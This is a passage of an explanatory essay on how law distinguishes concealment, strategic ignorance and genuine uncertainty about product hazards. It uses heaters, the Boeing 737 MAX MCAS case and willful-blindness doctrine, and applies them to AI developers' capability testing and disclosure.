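# Concealment, strategic ignorance and genuine uncertainty about what a product can do

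## What a company knows, avoids knowing and cannot know about its product

A company may leave a regulator, a customer or its own board uninformed about what its product can do through concealment, strategic ignorance or genuine uncertainty. *Concealment* is keeping a known fact from someone the company is obliged to tell, by silence, a half-truth or a false statement. A *half-truth* is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out. *Strategic ignorance* is when a company doesn't acquire information it could obtain, because having it would harm its interests. *Genuine uncertainty* is not knowing after a reasonable attempt to find out, and saying so accurately. Judges, regulators and philosophers have worked out the differences mostly on older products such as cars, cigarettes and fuels. They now matter for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because AI developers learn much of what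 their products can do only by testing them.

Concealment, strategic ignorance and genuine uncertainty are hard to tell apart from outside. In an invented example, three companies make the same portable electric heater. A regulator asks each about fire, and each replies, "We know of no hazard."

- One company ran the heater for 1,000 hours. The casing caught fire, and the chief engineer put the result in a drawer.
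- Another company had planned the same test. Its chief engineer noticed in early trials that the casing ran hot. He feared that a bad result would force a redesign, and he cancelled the test.
- The remaining company ran the best test available. One casing in forty scorched, and the chief engineer could not work out whether the heater or the laboratory's power supply was to blame.

All three companies make the same statement to the regulator. It is false only for the company that is hiding a result, and the other two can defend it word for word.

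### Four questions

Four questions help distinguish concealment, strategic ignorance and genuine uncertainty. Did the company have the information? If not, could it have obtained the information at reasonable cost? If so, why did it not? And what did the company say about what it knew and did not know?

| | Result in the drawer | Cancelled test | Unclear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the information? | Yes | No | No |
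| Could have got it at reasonable cost? | Already had it | Yes | No, the best test did not settle the matter |
| Why did it not? | Does not arise | Feared the answer | No available test could supply it |
| What did it say about its knowledge? | A falsehood | Something true that left out the cancelled test | Something true that left out the unclear result |

Answering the question about cost requires judgement, since almost any company could learn more by spending more. A 1,000-hour test takes about six weeks and uses up a few dozen heaters, which is little compared with the harm a house fire can do. A ten-year study of heaters in people's homes would give a better answer, but few people would accuse a company of strategic ignorance for not running one.

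It is harder to tell from outside why a company doesn't know something. Suppose the chief engineer had dropped the test because the laboratory closed, and had forgotten to book another. The company would know just as little about its heater, and the regulator would see the same gap in the file, but the reason would be carelessness, whereas the company in the example stayed ignorant because it expected to dislike the answer.

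Even the company that tested properly falls short on the last question. It could accurately have replied, "We tested for fire and could not rule it out." The company does not know whether its heater is dangerous, but it does know that the test was inconclusive, and it conceals that fact by withholding the result. If it had disclosed the result, its position would have been one of genuine uncertainty. The company that cancelled its test could also have replied accurately, "We have not tested for fire." That reply would have removed the deception, but the company would still not have known whether its heater was dangerous.

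A company can also move from one condition to another. If a laboratory later offers a cheap test that would explain the scorched casing, and the company declines it for fear of the answer, the company has gone from genuine uncertainty to strategic ignorance.

### The ladder of mental states

Much of this depends on the chief engineer's state of mind, and criminal law has standard terms for that. Lawyers call the guilty state of mind that a rule requires *scienter*. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a guide for state legislatures, defines four guilty states of mind in descending order of blame. Liability without fault ranks fifth, below all of them.

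A person acts *purposely* when he consciously aims to cause a result. An engineer who builds a heater to burn down a rival's warehouse acts purposely. A person acts *knowingly* when he is aware of a fact, or aware that a result is practically certain to follow. The engineer who has watched the casing burn and then ships a million heaters may want only the sales, but he knows that some of the heaters will burn. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening messages, the U.S. Supreme Court's majority said that courts do not often distinguish purpose from knowledge, and that a greater gap separates both from recklessness.

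*Recklessness* is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. An engineer is reckless if he notices that a heater's casing gets hot, thinks a fire is quite possible and ships the heaters anyway. *Negligence* is failing to notice a risk of that kind when one should have. An engineer is negligent if he never asks whether the plastic beside the heating element can melt, when any competent colleague would have asked.

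Under *liability without fault*, the defendant's state of mind doesn't matter. If a supplier delivers one bad batch of plastic that no reasonable inspection would have caught, and a house burns down as a result, the company pays. The Model Penal Code limits such liability to petty offences, which it calls violations, and to offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it. American civil law on defective products uses it more freely.

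The state of mind a rule requires determines whom it covers. Proof of a more culpable state of mind satisfies a rule that requires a less culpable one, so a rule against recklessly endangering buyers can cover both an engineer who hid a test result and one who cancelled the test. A rule that requires knowledge covers, on its face, only the engineer who hid the result. Courts can sometimes extend it through *willful blindness*, the doctrine that treats a person as knowing a fact if he believed it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

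Concealment, strategic ignorance and genuine uncertainty describe what a company knows and what it tells others. The ladder also covers what the company does next, so the three do not match its rungs one for one. The company with the unclear result could tell the regulator everything and still be reckless if it shipped a million heaters the next morning.

### Duties to report and duties to find out

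A company can have a *duty to report* information it already has and a *duty to find out* information it does not yet have, usually by testing. American consumer product law contains both, in neighbouring sections of the federal code.

*Title 15—Commerce and Trade* requires manufacturers to report possible product hazards to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator. A manufacturer must report immediately if it "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

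Such information can fall well short of proof. In its rules on *Substantial Product Hazard Reports*, CPSC (2019) requires firms to report even when no final determination of the risk is possible, and tells them not to wait for an injury. It expects them to study material including engineering and production data, laboratory findings, lawsuits and customers' complaints. CPSC staff advise firms, "when in doubt, report." So the company with one scorched casing in forty may well owe the regulator a report already, even though it is unsure.

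The reporting duty is harder to enforce against the company that cancelled its test, because that company has no result to report. Its engineer's observation that the casing ran hot might itself count as reportable information. CPSC also deems a firm to know what a reasonable person in its circumstances would know, including what it would have learned by checking complaints with due care and promptly investigating a death or serious injury. That rule is most useful once a complaint or an injury has been reported, and an investigator has much less to start from when a company has no complaints on file and has run no test.

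Manufacturers have a duty to find out about some products before anything has gone wrong. The certification section of *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* requires a manufacturer whose product falls under a safety rule to certify that it complies, based on a test of each product or a reasonable testing program. Before selling a children's product covered by such a rule, the manufacturer must send samples to an accredited outside laboratory. Makers of other products issue what CPSC's *General Use Products Certification and Testing* calls a General Certificate of Conformity.

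A company that cancels a test its certificate depends on has no proper basis for the certificate. But it only has to test for what the safety rules cover. If no rule covers casings that overheat after 1,000 hours, a heater company can cancel a test for this and still truthfully certify that its heater meets every rule that applies.

### AI models and their tests

An *AI model* is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer adjusts during training on large amounts of data, rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Designers do not list all of those abilities in advance, so developers have to test for them.

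A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, rather than what it usually does. A developer might give the model a series of hacking problems on an isolated computer network and count how many it solves. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for AI safety, treats a model's tendency to use such abilities, its *propensity*, as a separate matter that needs its own tests. A *system card* is the document in which a developer reports a model's evaluations and safeguards, usually at release. It serves the same purpose for readers outside the company as the one-sentence reply in the heater example, but is much longer.

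Developers can be in the same position as the company with the scorched casing. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

A test that finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a heater. Bengio and colleagues warn that when testers attack a model and find no risks, the risks may still be high, because testers with limited access or resources frequently miss flaws. Results also depend on *elicitation*, the effort a developer makes to bring out a model's best performance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the science of these evaluations as nascent and adds that unexpected capabilities often become known only after a system is in use. An AI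 developer can therefore be uncertain in good faith far more often than a heater company can, and outsiders will find it harder to disprove a false claim of uncertainty.

### Why outsiders depend on the company, and what a wrong classification costs

Regulators and boards rely on a company's own account because the company has the designs and test records and employs the people who can interpret them. With heaters, customer complaints, hospital burn cases and lawsuits provide some outside check on that account, but most of this evidence arrives after the harm.

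An AI model that a developer uses only internally may give outsiders no such evidence. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. The difficulty is partly circular, because regulators need facts such as a system's capabilities and the computing power used to train it to show that a law covers it, but they have no authority to compel the company to disclose those facts until they have shown that the law applies.

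A board of directors can demand a file or order a test, but it has to know what to ask for. Directors meet a few times a year and read papers that managers prepare, so an engineer who leaves a result out of those papers keeps it from the board as effectively as from the regulator. If a test is cancelled, there is no result to report. SB 53, a California law on large AI developers, creates another route for information inside the company. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, developers must give certain employees an anonymous channel for reporting concerns and monthly updates on any investigation.

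An outsider who misjudges a company's condition will probably also choose the wrong remedy. If the regulator believes that the company with the drawer is merely uncertain, it will call for research into a question the company has already answered, while people go on buying the heater. If it suspects the company that cancelled its test of hiding a result, it will demand documents, find none and perhaps conclude that nothing is wrong, when it should have ordered the company to run the test. And if it accepts that company's ignorance as honest, competitors will learn that they can cancel an awkward test without penalty.

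A regulator can also mistake genuine uncertainty for concealment. If it punishes a company that looked for a hazard and could not confirm it, other companies have a reason to test less and write less down. The U.S. Supreme Court weighed a similar pair of errors in *Counterman*. Requiring prosecutors to prove a guilty state of mind lets some culpable speakers escape, because the state cannot show what they were thinking, but dropping the requirement makes honest speakers keep quiet for fear of a mistake. The majority chose recklessness as the standard.

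The comparison with companies holds only in part. According to the same opinion, commercial speech is less vulnerable to this chilling effect than most other speech, and a company that sells heaters will keep describing them. Testing is easier to discourage, because a company can skip a voluntary test without anyone outside noticing. CPSC makes candour slightly less risky for the company with the scorched casing by allowing a firm that reports a possible hazard to deny, in the same report, that its information points to a defect.

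## Hiding what is known

Concealment has four elements: there is a fact, the speaker knows it, it matters to the listener, and the speaker either has a duty to disclose it or has said something that misleads without it. The heater company with the burned casing in its drawer meets all four, but real cases are seldom so clear.

### Facts, suspicions and preliminary results

Suppose an engineer at the heater company has never liked the plastic in the casing. His dislike is an opinion, and the company can leave it out of a report without concealing a hazard. But if he dislikes the plastic because three samples melted on his bench, the melting is a fact that he knows.

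It is harder to say when he knows that the heater is dangerous. One hot casing makes him suspect a hazard. When one casing in forty scorches, he knows that it scorched but not why. If he replaces the laboratory's power supply and another casing scorches, he loses his best innocent explanation. If a second laboratory then gets the same result, he can no longer honestly say that he only suspects a hazard. No rule sets a percentage at which suspicion becomes knowledge, so a court has to infer what he believed from what he wrote and what he did next.

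Disclosure rules often apply before that point, as the CPSC's reporting duty does. Item 303, the securities rule at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), requires companies to describe "known trends or uncertainties" that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenue or income. Under such a rule, a company that knows of an uncertainty may have to report it.

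Lawyers call a fact's importance to the listener *materiality*. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *US vs. Forkner Memorandum Opinion* (2022), a ruling in the prosecution of a Boeing pilot, defines a fact as material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding what to do. A fact is also material if the speaker knows, or has reason to know, that this particular listener is likely to think it important, even though a reasonable person would not. For example, suppose a customer tells a heater salesman that she never buys anything made on a Friday. If he then scratches the manufacturing date off a heater, he has hidden a material fact from her, even though hardly anyone else would care which day it was made.

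### Silence and half-truths

The remaining element is a duty to speak or a misleading statement. The outcome of *Macquarie* depended on the difference between them. Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation owned a subsidiary that stored bulk liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, a refinery by-product containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations' shipping agency, adopted a rule capping sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining, and its share price fell by around 41%.

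Moab Partners, an investor, sued, arguing that Item 303 required Macquarie to disclose the effect of the cap and that its silence was therefore fraud under Rule 10b-5(b). That rule prohibits false statements of material fact and the omission of material facts needed to keep the "statements made" from being misleading.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion distinguishes a half-truth from a *pure omission*, in which a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning. A child who eats a whole cake and doesn't tell his parents commits a pure omission, but if he tells them he had dessert, he tells a half-truth. The opinion also gives an example of a half-truth from contract law, in which a seller of land discloses that two new roads may run nearby but doesn't mention a third that might cut the property in half.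 Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions, even when the speaker had a duty to disclose.

A company can therefore break a duty to disclose without committing this kind of fraud. If Item 303 did require Macquarie to disclose what it knew about the cap, its silence was concealment, but investors still could not sue over the silence alone under Rule 10b-5(b). Moab warned that this would give companies broad immunity. The Supreme Court answered that the Securities and Exchange Commission can still enforce Item 303, and that investors can still sue when a missing fact turns a statement into a half-truth. Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 also makes companies liable for some pure omissions. It applies when a registration statement, the document a company files before offering shares, leaves out a material fact that the law requires it to contain.

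The court expressly declined to decide when a statement is misleading as a half-truth, which is the harder question for any company that describes its own tests.

### "Our tests found no hazard"

Suppose the heater company runs twenty new heaters for one hour each on a concrete floor. None catches fire, and the company tells a chain of shops, "Our tests found no hazard." This is true, but the shops will probably assume that the tests resembled ordinary use, in which people leave heaters running all night on carpets. If the chief engineer knows that such casings tend to fail after several hundred hours, he also knows that a one-hour test could not have found the problem. The shops don't know that, and the company is encouraging them to think that someone has checked for it.

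In an earlier case that *Macquarie* quotes, the Supreme Court wrote that "literal accuracy is not enough". The company can fix its sentence by adding the missing facts, though few buyers would find the result as reassuring: "We ran twenty new heaters for one hour each on concrete, and none caught fire."

A narrow test does not always produce a half-truth. The shops may have ordered the one-hour test themselves, in which case they know its limits. Or the chief engineer may believe that an hour is long enough. In that case he may be careless, but he is not hiding anything he knows.

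The same problem arises when an AI developer says its evaluations found no dangerous hacking ability. Readers need to know how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use. Some AI statutes now include their own rules against false statements.

### The duty to correct

Someone who makes a false statement in good faith conceals nothing. But if he learns the truth while the listener is still relying on the statement, staying silent is no longer a pure omission, because after what he said, silence implies that nothing has changed. The obligation to correct the earlier statement is called the *duty to correct*. Securities lawyers sometimes speak of a *duty to update* when the statement was true at first and later events made it false.

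Suppose the heater company tells the regulator in March that its casing can withstand 200°C. The supplier switches to a cheaper plastic in June, and the chief engineer finds out in September. The company's statement becomes false in June, but the engineer conceals nothing before September because he doesn't know about the switch. If he then lets the regulator approve the heater based on the March statement, he is concealing what he knows.

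The borderline cases concern whether people still rely on what the company told them. A regulator that has tested the new plastic itself no longer depends on the company's statement from March, and few people would expect the company to track down every reader of a ten-year-old brochure.

### What Boeing's software could do

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX, a more fuel-efficient version of its 737 airliner, in 2011. The new aircraft's larger engines changed its aerodynamics and made its nose pitch up during a high-speed, wind-up turn, a corkscrew-like manoeuvre that matters for certification but that no pilot would fly with passengers on board. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal tail. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing accepted as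 true an account of what it had told regulators about MCAS.

One group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the U.S. aviation regulator, decided whether the aircraft was airworthy, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training 737 pilots would need to fly it. Boeing wanted no more than "Level B" training, which pilots could do on a computer. A higher level could have required sessions in a full-flight simulator, and Boeing estimated that avoiding those sessions saved $243.6 million.

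In June 2015 Boeing employees told the Evaluation Group that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed, wind-up turn, which was how Boeing had originally designed it. Boeing then widened MCAS's speed range from about Mach 0.6–0.8 to about Mach 0.2–0.8, where Mach 1 is the speed of sound. The new range covered nearly every speed at which the aircraft flew, including those around take-off and landing. Boeing told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the change but not the Evaluation Group, which provisionally chose Level B in August 2016.

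On 15 November 2016, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, was using a simulator when MCAS seemed to activate at low speed. He messaged another technical pilot that MCAS was now active down to Mach 0.2, or at least that a simulator engineer thought so. Then he wrote, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The other pilot replied that it wasn't a lie, because no one had told them.

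The reply was fair as a description of the past. A lie requires the speaker to believe that what he says is false, and nothing in the messages suggests that Forkner believed that in 2015. But "unknowingly" no longer applied once he knew. According to the facts Boeing admitted, he asked a senior engineer, who confirmed that MCAS could activate outside the high-speed turn. An Evaluation Group employee asked Forkner about the simulator session, and he did not mention the wider range of conditions in which MCAS could activate.

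A week after the session, Forkner proposed deleting a reference to MCAS from the group's draft report on the aircraft, "since it's outside normal operating envelope". He repeated the request in January 2017. The group had earlier agreed to leave MCAS out because it believed that the software worked only in a manoeuvre airline pilots never fly. That was no longer true, but his edits still relied on the agreement. If he knew of the change, he was already concealing it by staying silent, and each edit added a new misleading statement.

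The group's report, published in July 2017, specified Level B training and did not mention MCAS. Pilots' manuals did not mention it either. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The group learned of MCAS's wider operating range only after that crash. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. MCAS had activated on both flights.

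Boeing admitted to deception about the range of conditions in which MCAS could operate. The software also had a serious design flaw. *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, a *Seattle Times* report reprinted by AviationPros, explains that a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS by mistake. Prosecutors did not accuse Forkner of hiding that flaw.

### One admission and one acquittal

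In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge later if the company kept its promises. Under this deferred prosecution agreement, Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion to compensate airlines, $500 million for the families of the dead, and a $243.6 million penalty equal to what it had saved on simulator training. The Justice Department attributed the deception to "misleading statements, half-truths, and omissions" by two technical pilots, and found that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

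A grand jury charged Forkner that October. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2021) alleged that he knew he had a duty to give the Evaluation Group complete information and that he defrauded two airlines by withholding it. Two of the six counts concerned false statements about an aircraft "part". Boeing had admitted in its agreement that MCAS was a part, but Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed both counts because the statute covers only tangible objects and MCAS is computer code.

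Forkner's lawyers also argued that there could be no fraud because others at the FAA knew about the wider range. O'Connor refused to dismiss the case on that ground. The District Court opinion states that a victim's negligence is no defence to a crime, though a jury could consider the FAA's knowledge when deciding whether the information was material. So a company cannot safely assume that telling one office of a regulator fulfils its duty to inform another.

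The four remaining counts, all of wire fraud, went to trial in March 2022. The jury acquitted Forkner in less than two hours. Jurors do not give reasons, but according to AviationPros the main question at trial was whether he had learned of the change. Gerger Hennessy Martin's *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), a presentation by his lawyers, reduces the government's evidence of his knowledge to "The Chat" and "The Phone Call".

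Both the "shocker" message and the phone call could be challenged as evidence. A Boeing test pilot testified that the simulator had malfunctioned, that Forkner had reported the fault, and that MCAS could not have activated in the conditions he was simulating. If so, the message recorded a mistaken suspicion about what had happened in the simulator, although MCAS's range really had widened. The phone call was stronger evidence, because David Loffing, a senior engineer, testified that Forkner had called him to ask about the range and that he had told Forkner it had changed. But the defence pointed out that no email, text or memo recorded the call. It also showed that Boeing's engineers had kept sending Forkner's group a document that still described the old design.

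Forkner's counterpart at the FAA, Stacey Klein, testified that he had lied to her. She could establish what he told her and what he left out, but she could not directly observe what he knew. If he never learned of the change, he kept making a false statement in good faith while people who knew about the change worked elsewhere in Boeing. Knowledge was similarly scattered in the General Motors ignition switch case.

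Forkner's acquittal does not contradict Boeing's admission. A jury may acquit someone who probably did what prosecutors allege, because it can convict only if it is sure beyond reasonable doubt. Boeing settled to avoid a trial, so no jury tested its account against that standard. The admission was binding on Boeing but did not prove anything against Forkner.

### The case against Boeing since 2021

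Two days before Boeing's agreement was due to expire in January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May, the U.S. Department of Justice found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run a compliance programme capable of preventing and detecting fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal.

In May 2025 the Justice Department changed course and asked to drop the charge under a new deal. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists the terms as a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for safety and compliance. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors argued a jury might acquit Boeing entirely. This argument is surprising because Boeing had promised in 2021 not to dispute the statement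 of facts if the case went to trial.

O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, saying that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to block it. The families appealed, arguing that prosecutors had not properly consulted them. The federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, complains in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the court called their challenge premature in 2023 and then too late in 2026. The court declined to rehear the case in May 2026 (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Boeing has admitted that its employees deceived the FAA about MCAS but has not been convicted over the deception.

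## When the law treats deliberate avoidance as knowledge

The main question at Forkner's trial was whether anyone had told him that MCAS's range had widened. An employee who fears that kind of question can try to avoid being told. A law that punishes only people who know a fact would then not cover him. Courts have mostly closed this gap with the doctrine of willful blindness, but they disagree about what counts as deliberately avoiding knowledge, and the disagreement matters to any company that decides not to run a test.

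### Early cases and the Model Penal Code

English judges began developing the doctrine around the 1860s. The classic example is an innkeeper who believes his guests are gambling in the back room and makes sure never to go in. In an 1882 American prosecution, the trial judge told jurors it was a "great misapprehension" to think a person could close his eyes to all sources of information and then plead ignorance.

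In the leading modern case, a stranger in a Tijuana bar offered Charles Jewell and a friend $100 to drive a car into the United States. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right", but Jewell accepted. He looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the boot, where he noticed an empty space but did not investigate it. At the border, customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the boot and the rear seat.

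Jewell said he had not known about the marijuana. The trial judge told the jury it could still convict him if his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction nine to four. Writing for the majority in *United States v. Jewell*, Browning (1976) argued that if only certain knowledge counted, drug couriers would avoid finding out for certain what they were carrying, and a jury that believed them would have to acquit. He also pointed out that people ordinarily say they "know" things without being absolutely certain of them.

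Browning relied on a clause of the Model Penal Code under which a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. The clause does not require him to have avoided finding out, so a heater engineer who thinks the casing will very probably catch fire at its normal temperature counts as knowing this even if he has never had the chance to test it. If he saw the same warning signs but honestly concluded that the casing was safe, he would not count as knowing, even if his conclusion was foolish.

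The drafters limited the clause to existing facts. Whether the plastic melts at 150°C is one, so awareness of a high probability is enough. For future results, such as heaters burning down a house next winter, the Code requires awareness of practical certainty. Most product tests check for a property the product already has, so the clause suits them well.

Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on the Ninth Circuit, dissented because the instruction to Jewell's jury left out both parts of the clause, the high probability and the requirement to acquit if Jewell honestly believed that the car contained no drugs. Kennedy imagined a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother gives him a wrapped present. Even if the child decides not to find out what is inside until he gets home, he is innocent unless he thinks it probably contains drugs. Kennedy returned to the subject 35 years later as a Supreme Court justice.

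### The copied deep fryer

The U.S. Supreme Court first set out a full test for willful blindness in a patent case. According to the text on FindLaw, the French company SEB invented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool and patented it in the United States in 1991. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech Appliances, to supply fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. The fryer carried no American patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market.

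Pentalpha then hired an attorney to check whether selling its fryer would infringe any patent, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's fryer. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter in August 1997 saying that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha started selling to Sunbeam that month. It heard about the patent in April 1998, after SEB sued Sunbeam, and went on to sell fryers to two other American retailers.

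SEB sued Pentalpha for *induced infringement*, which means actively leading someone else to infringe a patent. There was no direct evidence that Pentalpha had known of the patent before April 1998. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, still ruled for SEB, holding that Pentalpha had "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that a patent existed and that this was a form of actual knowledge.

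The Supreme Court considered that test too weak. Alito (2011), in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.*, wrote for eight of the nine justices that induced infringement requires knowledge, and that willful blindness can supply it if the defendant meets two requirements:

- *Belief.* He must subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
- *Action.* He must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

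The Federal Circuit's test fell short on both requirements, because a "known risk" can be much smaller than a high probability, and a person can be indifferent to a risk without actively trying to avoid learning about it.

SEB still won, because the justices thought a jury could easily have found both requirements met. Pentalpha had researched the market and knew that SEB's fryer was selling well. Its president, John Sham, held many American patents and knew that products for foreign markets usually lack American patent markings. Most tellingly, he had not told the attorney that Pentalpha's design was copied from SEB's. Alito could think of no motive for this except to give Pentalpha plausible deniability if someone later accused it of infringement.

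With slightly different facts, Sham would have been only reckless or negligent. If he had thought there was a one-in-five chance of a patent and sold the fryers without checking, he would have been reckless, because he would have knowingly taken a substantial risk. If it had never occurred to him that a new and successful product might be patented, he would have been negligent. To be willfully blind, he had to think a patent very likely and do something to avoid finding it. The opinion sets no percentage for "high probability", but it quotes the English scholar Glanville Williams, who would limit the doctrine to cases where one can "almost" say that the defendant actually knew.

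### Kennedy's objection

Kennedy was the only dissenter. He agreed that the patent statute requires knowledge, but argued that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy. A manufacturer may think it highly probable that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it does not. Kennedy wrote that such a person cannot be said to know that the product infringes. He also doubted that avoiding knowledge is always as blameworthy as having it, and thought legislators should decide the question.

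Kennedy argued that the doctrine is unnecessary in practice because juries usually infer what a defendant knew from what he did. The missing patent markings and the uninformed attorney might have persuaded a jury that Pentalpha actually knew. He also objected that the court appeared to be setting a rule for every federal crime that requires knowledge, in a civil case where no criminal defence lawyers had submitted arguments.

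In *Jewell*, Browning had already answered the practical argument. Some couriers do not know what they are carrying, and if the law demands positive knowledge, a jury can convict them only by misjudging their honesty or ignoring the law. The same problem arises when a product test is cancelled. An engineer may truthfully say he does not know whether the casing would have failed, and a jury that found he did know would be wrong. But Kennedy's argument is strong when the earlier evidence was good enough that the test would have been a formality.

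### Is skipping a test an action?

The requirement of deliberate action was largely new. O'Toole (2011), in *Patently Unusual*, observed that few if any courts had required separate proof of such action, and that the Supreme Court gave little guidance beyond the facts of *Global-Tech*. The Court had said the appeals courts agreed on its two requirements, but an Eighth Circuit decision it cited treats ignorance as deliberate if a defendant had strong warning signs and "intentionally failed to investigate". Simons (2022) complains that *Global-Tech* "glosses over" such differences, and says that the Model Penal Code does not require proof of deliberate avoidance.

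A company that makes heaters, cars or AI models can nearly always avoid an unwelcome test result by not running the test. If not testing never counts as an action, a careful company can avoid meeting the action requirement by never scheduling awkward tests, so that it never has to cancel one. But if every decision not to test counts, the requirement adds almost nothing, because anyone who suspected a defect and sold the product without checking would meet it. Such a person closely resembles the "deliberately indifferent" defendant whom the Supreme Court said was not willfully blind.

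The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, has dealt with this problem more than most courts. *United States v. Roberto Macias* (Posner, 2015) concerned a man who moved money from the United States to Mexico for a drug cartel. Macias had once smuggled migrants and said he assumed the money came from that trade. He never asked where it came from, but the court reversed his drug conspiracy conviction because he had taken no active step to avoid the truth.

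Posner compared two landlords who suspect their tenants of crime. One changes his usual route so that he won't pass the house and see something. The other's route never went past the house, and he doesn't go out of his way to look. The first landlord is avoiding knowledge, while the second only lacks curiosity. On this view, an engineer who cancels a scheduled test is also avoiding knowledge, but one who never schedules it is not.

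But Posner added that failing to ask can be unnatural, "a violation of duty", and perhaps equivalent to evasive action. Macias had no duty or need to know where the cartel's money came from, but a manufacturer needs to know whether its product catches fire, and the law sometimes requires it to find out.

A person's usual practice can also show that an omission was deliberate. Justia's *United States v. Chogsom* (2019) summarises a Seventh Circuit case about a businessman named Tantchev, who shipped containers with stolen cars in them. He had not scrutinised the containers as he did other parts of his business, and the court held that the jury could draw a negative inference from the difference. By the same reasoning, if a car company crash-tests every model except the one its engineers are worried about, a jury might infer that the company was avoiding the result.

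In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld a conviction mainly on the basis of questions the defendant had not asked. *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (LAW.co, 2026) concerns an Illinois chiropractor who defrauded Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Her clinic stuck pain-relief devices to patients' ears with adhesive. The devices fell off after about a week, but she billed them under a code for surgically implanted devices. Each device cost her $500 or less, and Medicare paid an average of $6,500. Six employees separately told her that something seemed wrong with the code.

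Musselman argued that she had not deliberately avoided the truth, because she had asked the manufacturer. The manufacturer referred her to its own consultant, who said the code was correct. But others had already warned her not to trust vendors on billing, and she could have asked Medicare or a certified coder with no stake in the answer. The court wrote that defendants cannot protect themselves by "taking steps that are obviously not going to produce real answers". It accepted that there was little evidence of physical avoidance, but held that a business owner has a heightened obligation to ask obvious questions when she sees warning signs.

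This reasoning could apply to a company that runs a test designed to find nothing. If the heater company's engineer knows that casings fail only after several hundred hours, running them for one hour is rather like asking the vendor. But *Musselman* gives weaker support for treating a failure to test as an action. The trial judge called the decision to give the jury a willful-blindness instruction "a close call", and the appeals court deferred to him. The instruction told jurors not to convict Musselman merely for failing to try to discover the truth. She could also have settled the matter with a phone call. A crash test, by contrast, destroys a car and can take weeks to prepare, so a jury has less reason to infer that someone who skipped it was afraid of the answer.

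Other appeals judges remain uneasy about these instructions. The Fifth Circuit (2025) upheld the convictions of a physician's assistant who had billed Medicare for amniotic fluid injections that it did not cover. Judge James Dennis agreed with the result but thought it at least debatable whether the trial judge should have given the jury a deliberate-ignorance instruction. The decision has little value as precedent because the court did not designate it for publication and Dennis thought any mistake was harmless.

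Jury instructions also vary in wording. The instruction in *Musselman* required "deliberate action", while the Ninth Circuit's model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, requires only that the defendant "deliberately avoided learning the truth". An omission can satisfy the Ninth Circuit's wording more easily.

### Three crash tests that did not happen

Suppose a car company is about to launch a small van. Its fuel tank sits close to the rear bumper, and a crash test would show whether a rear-end collision tears the tank open.

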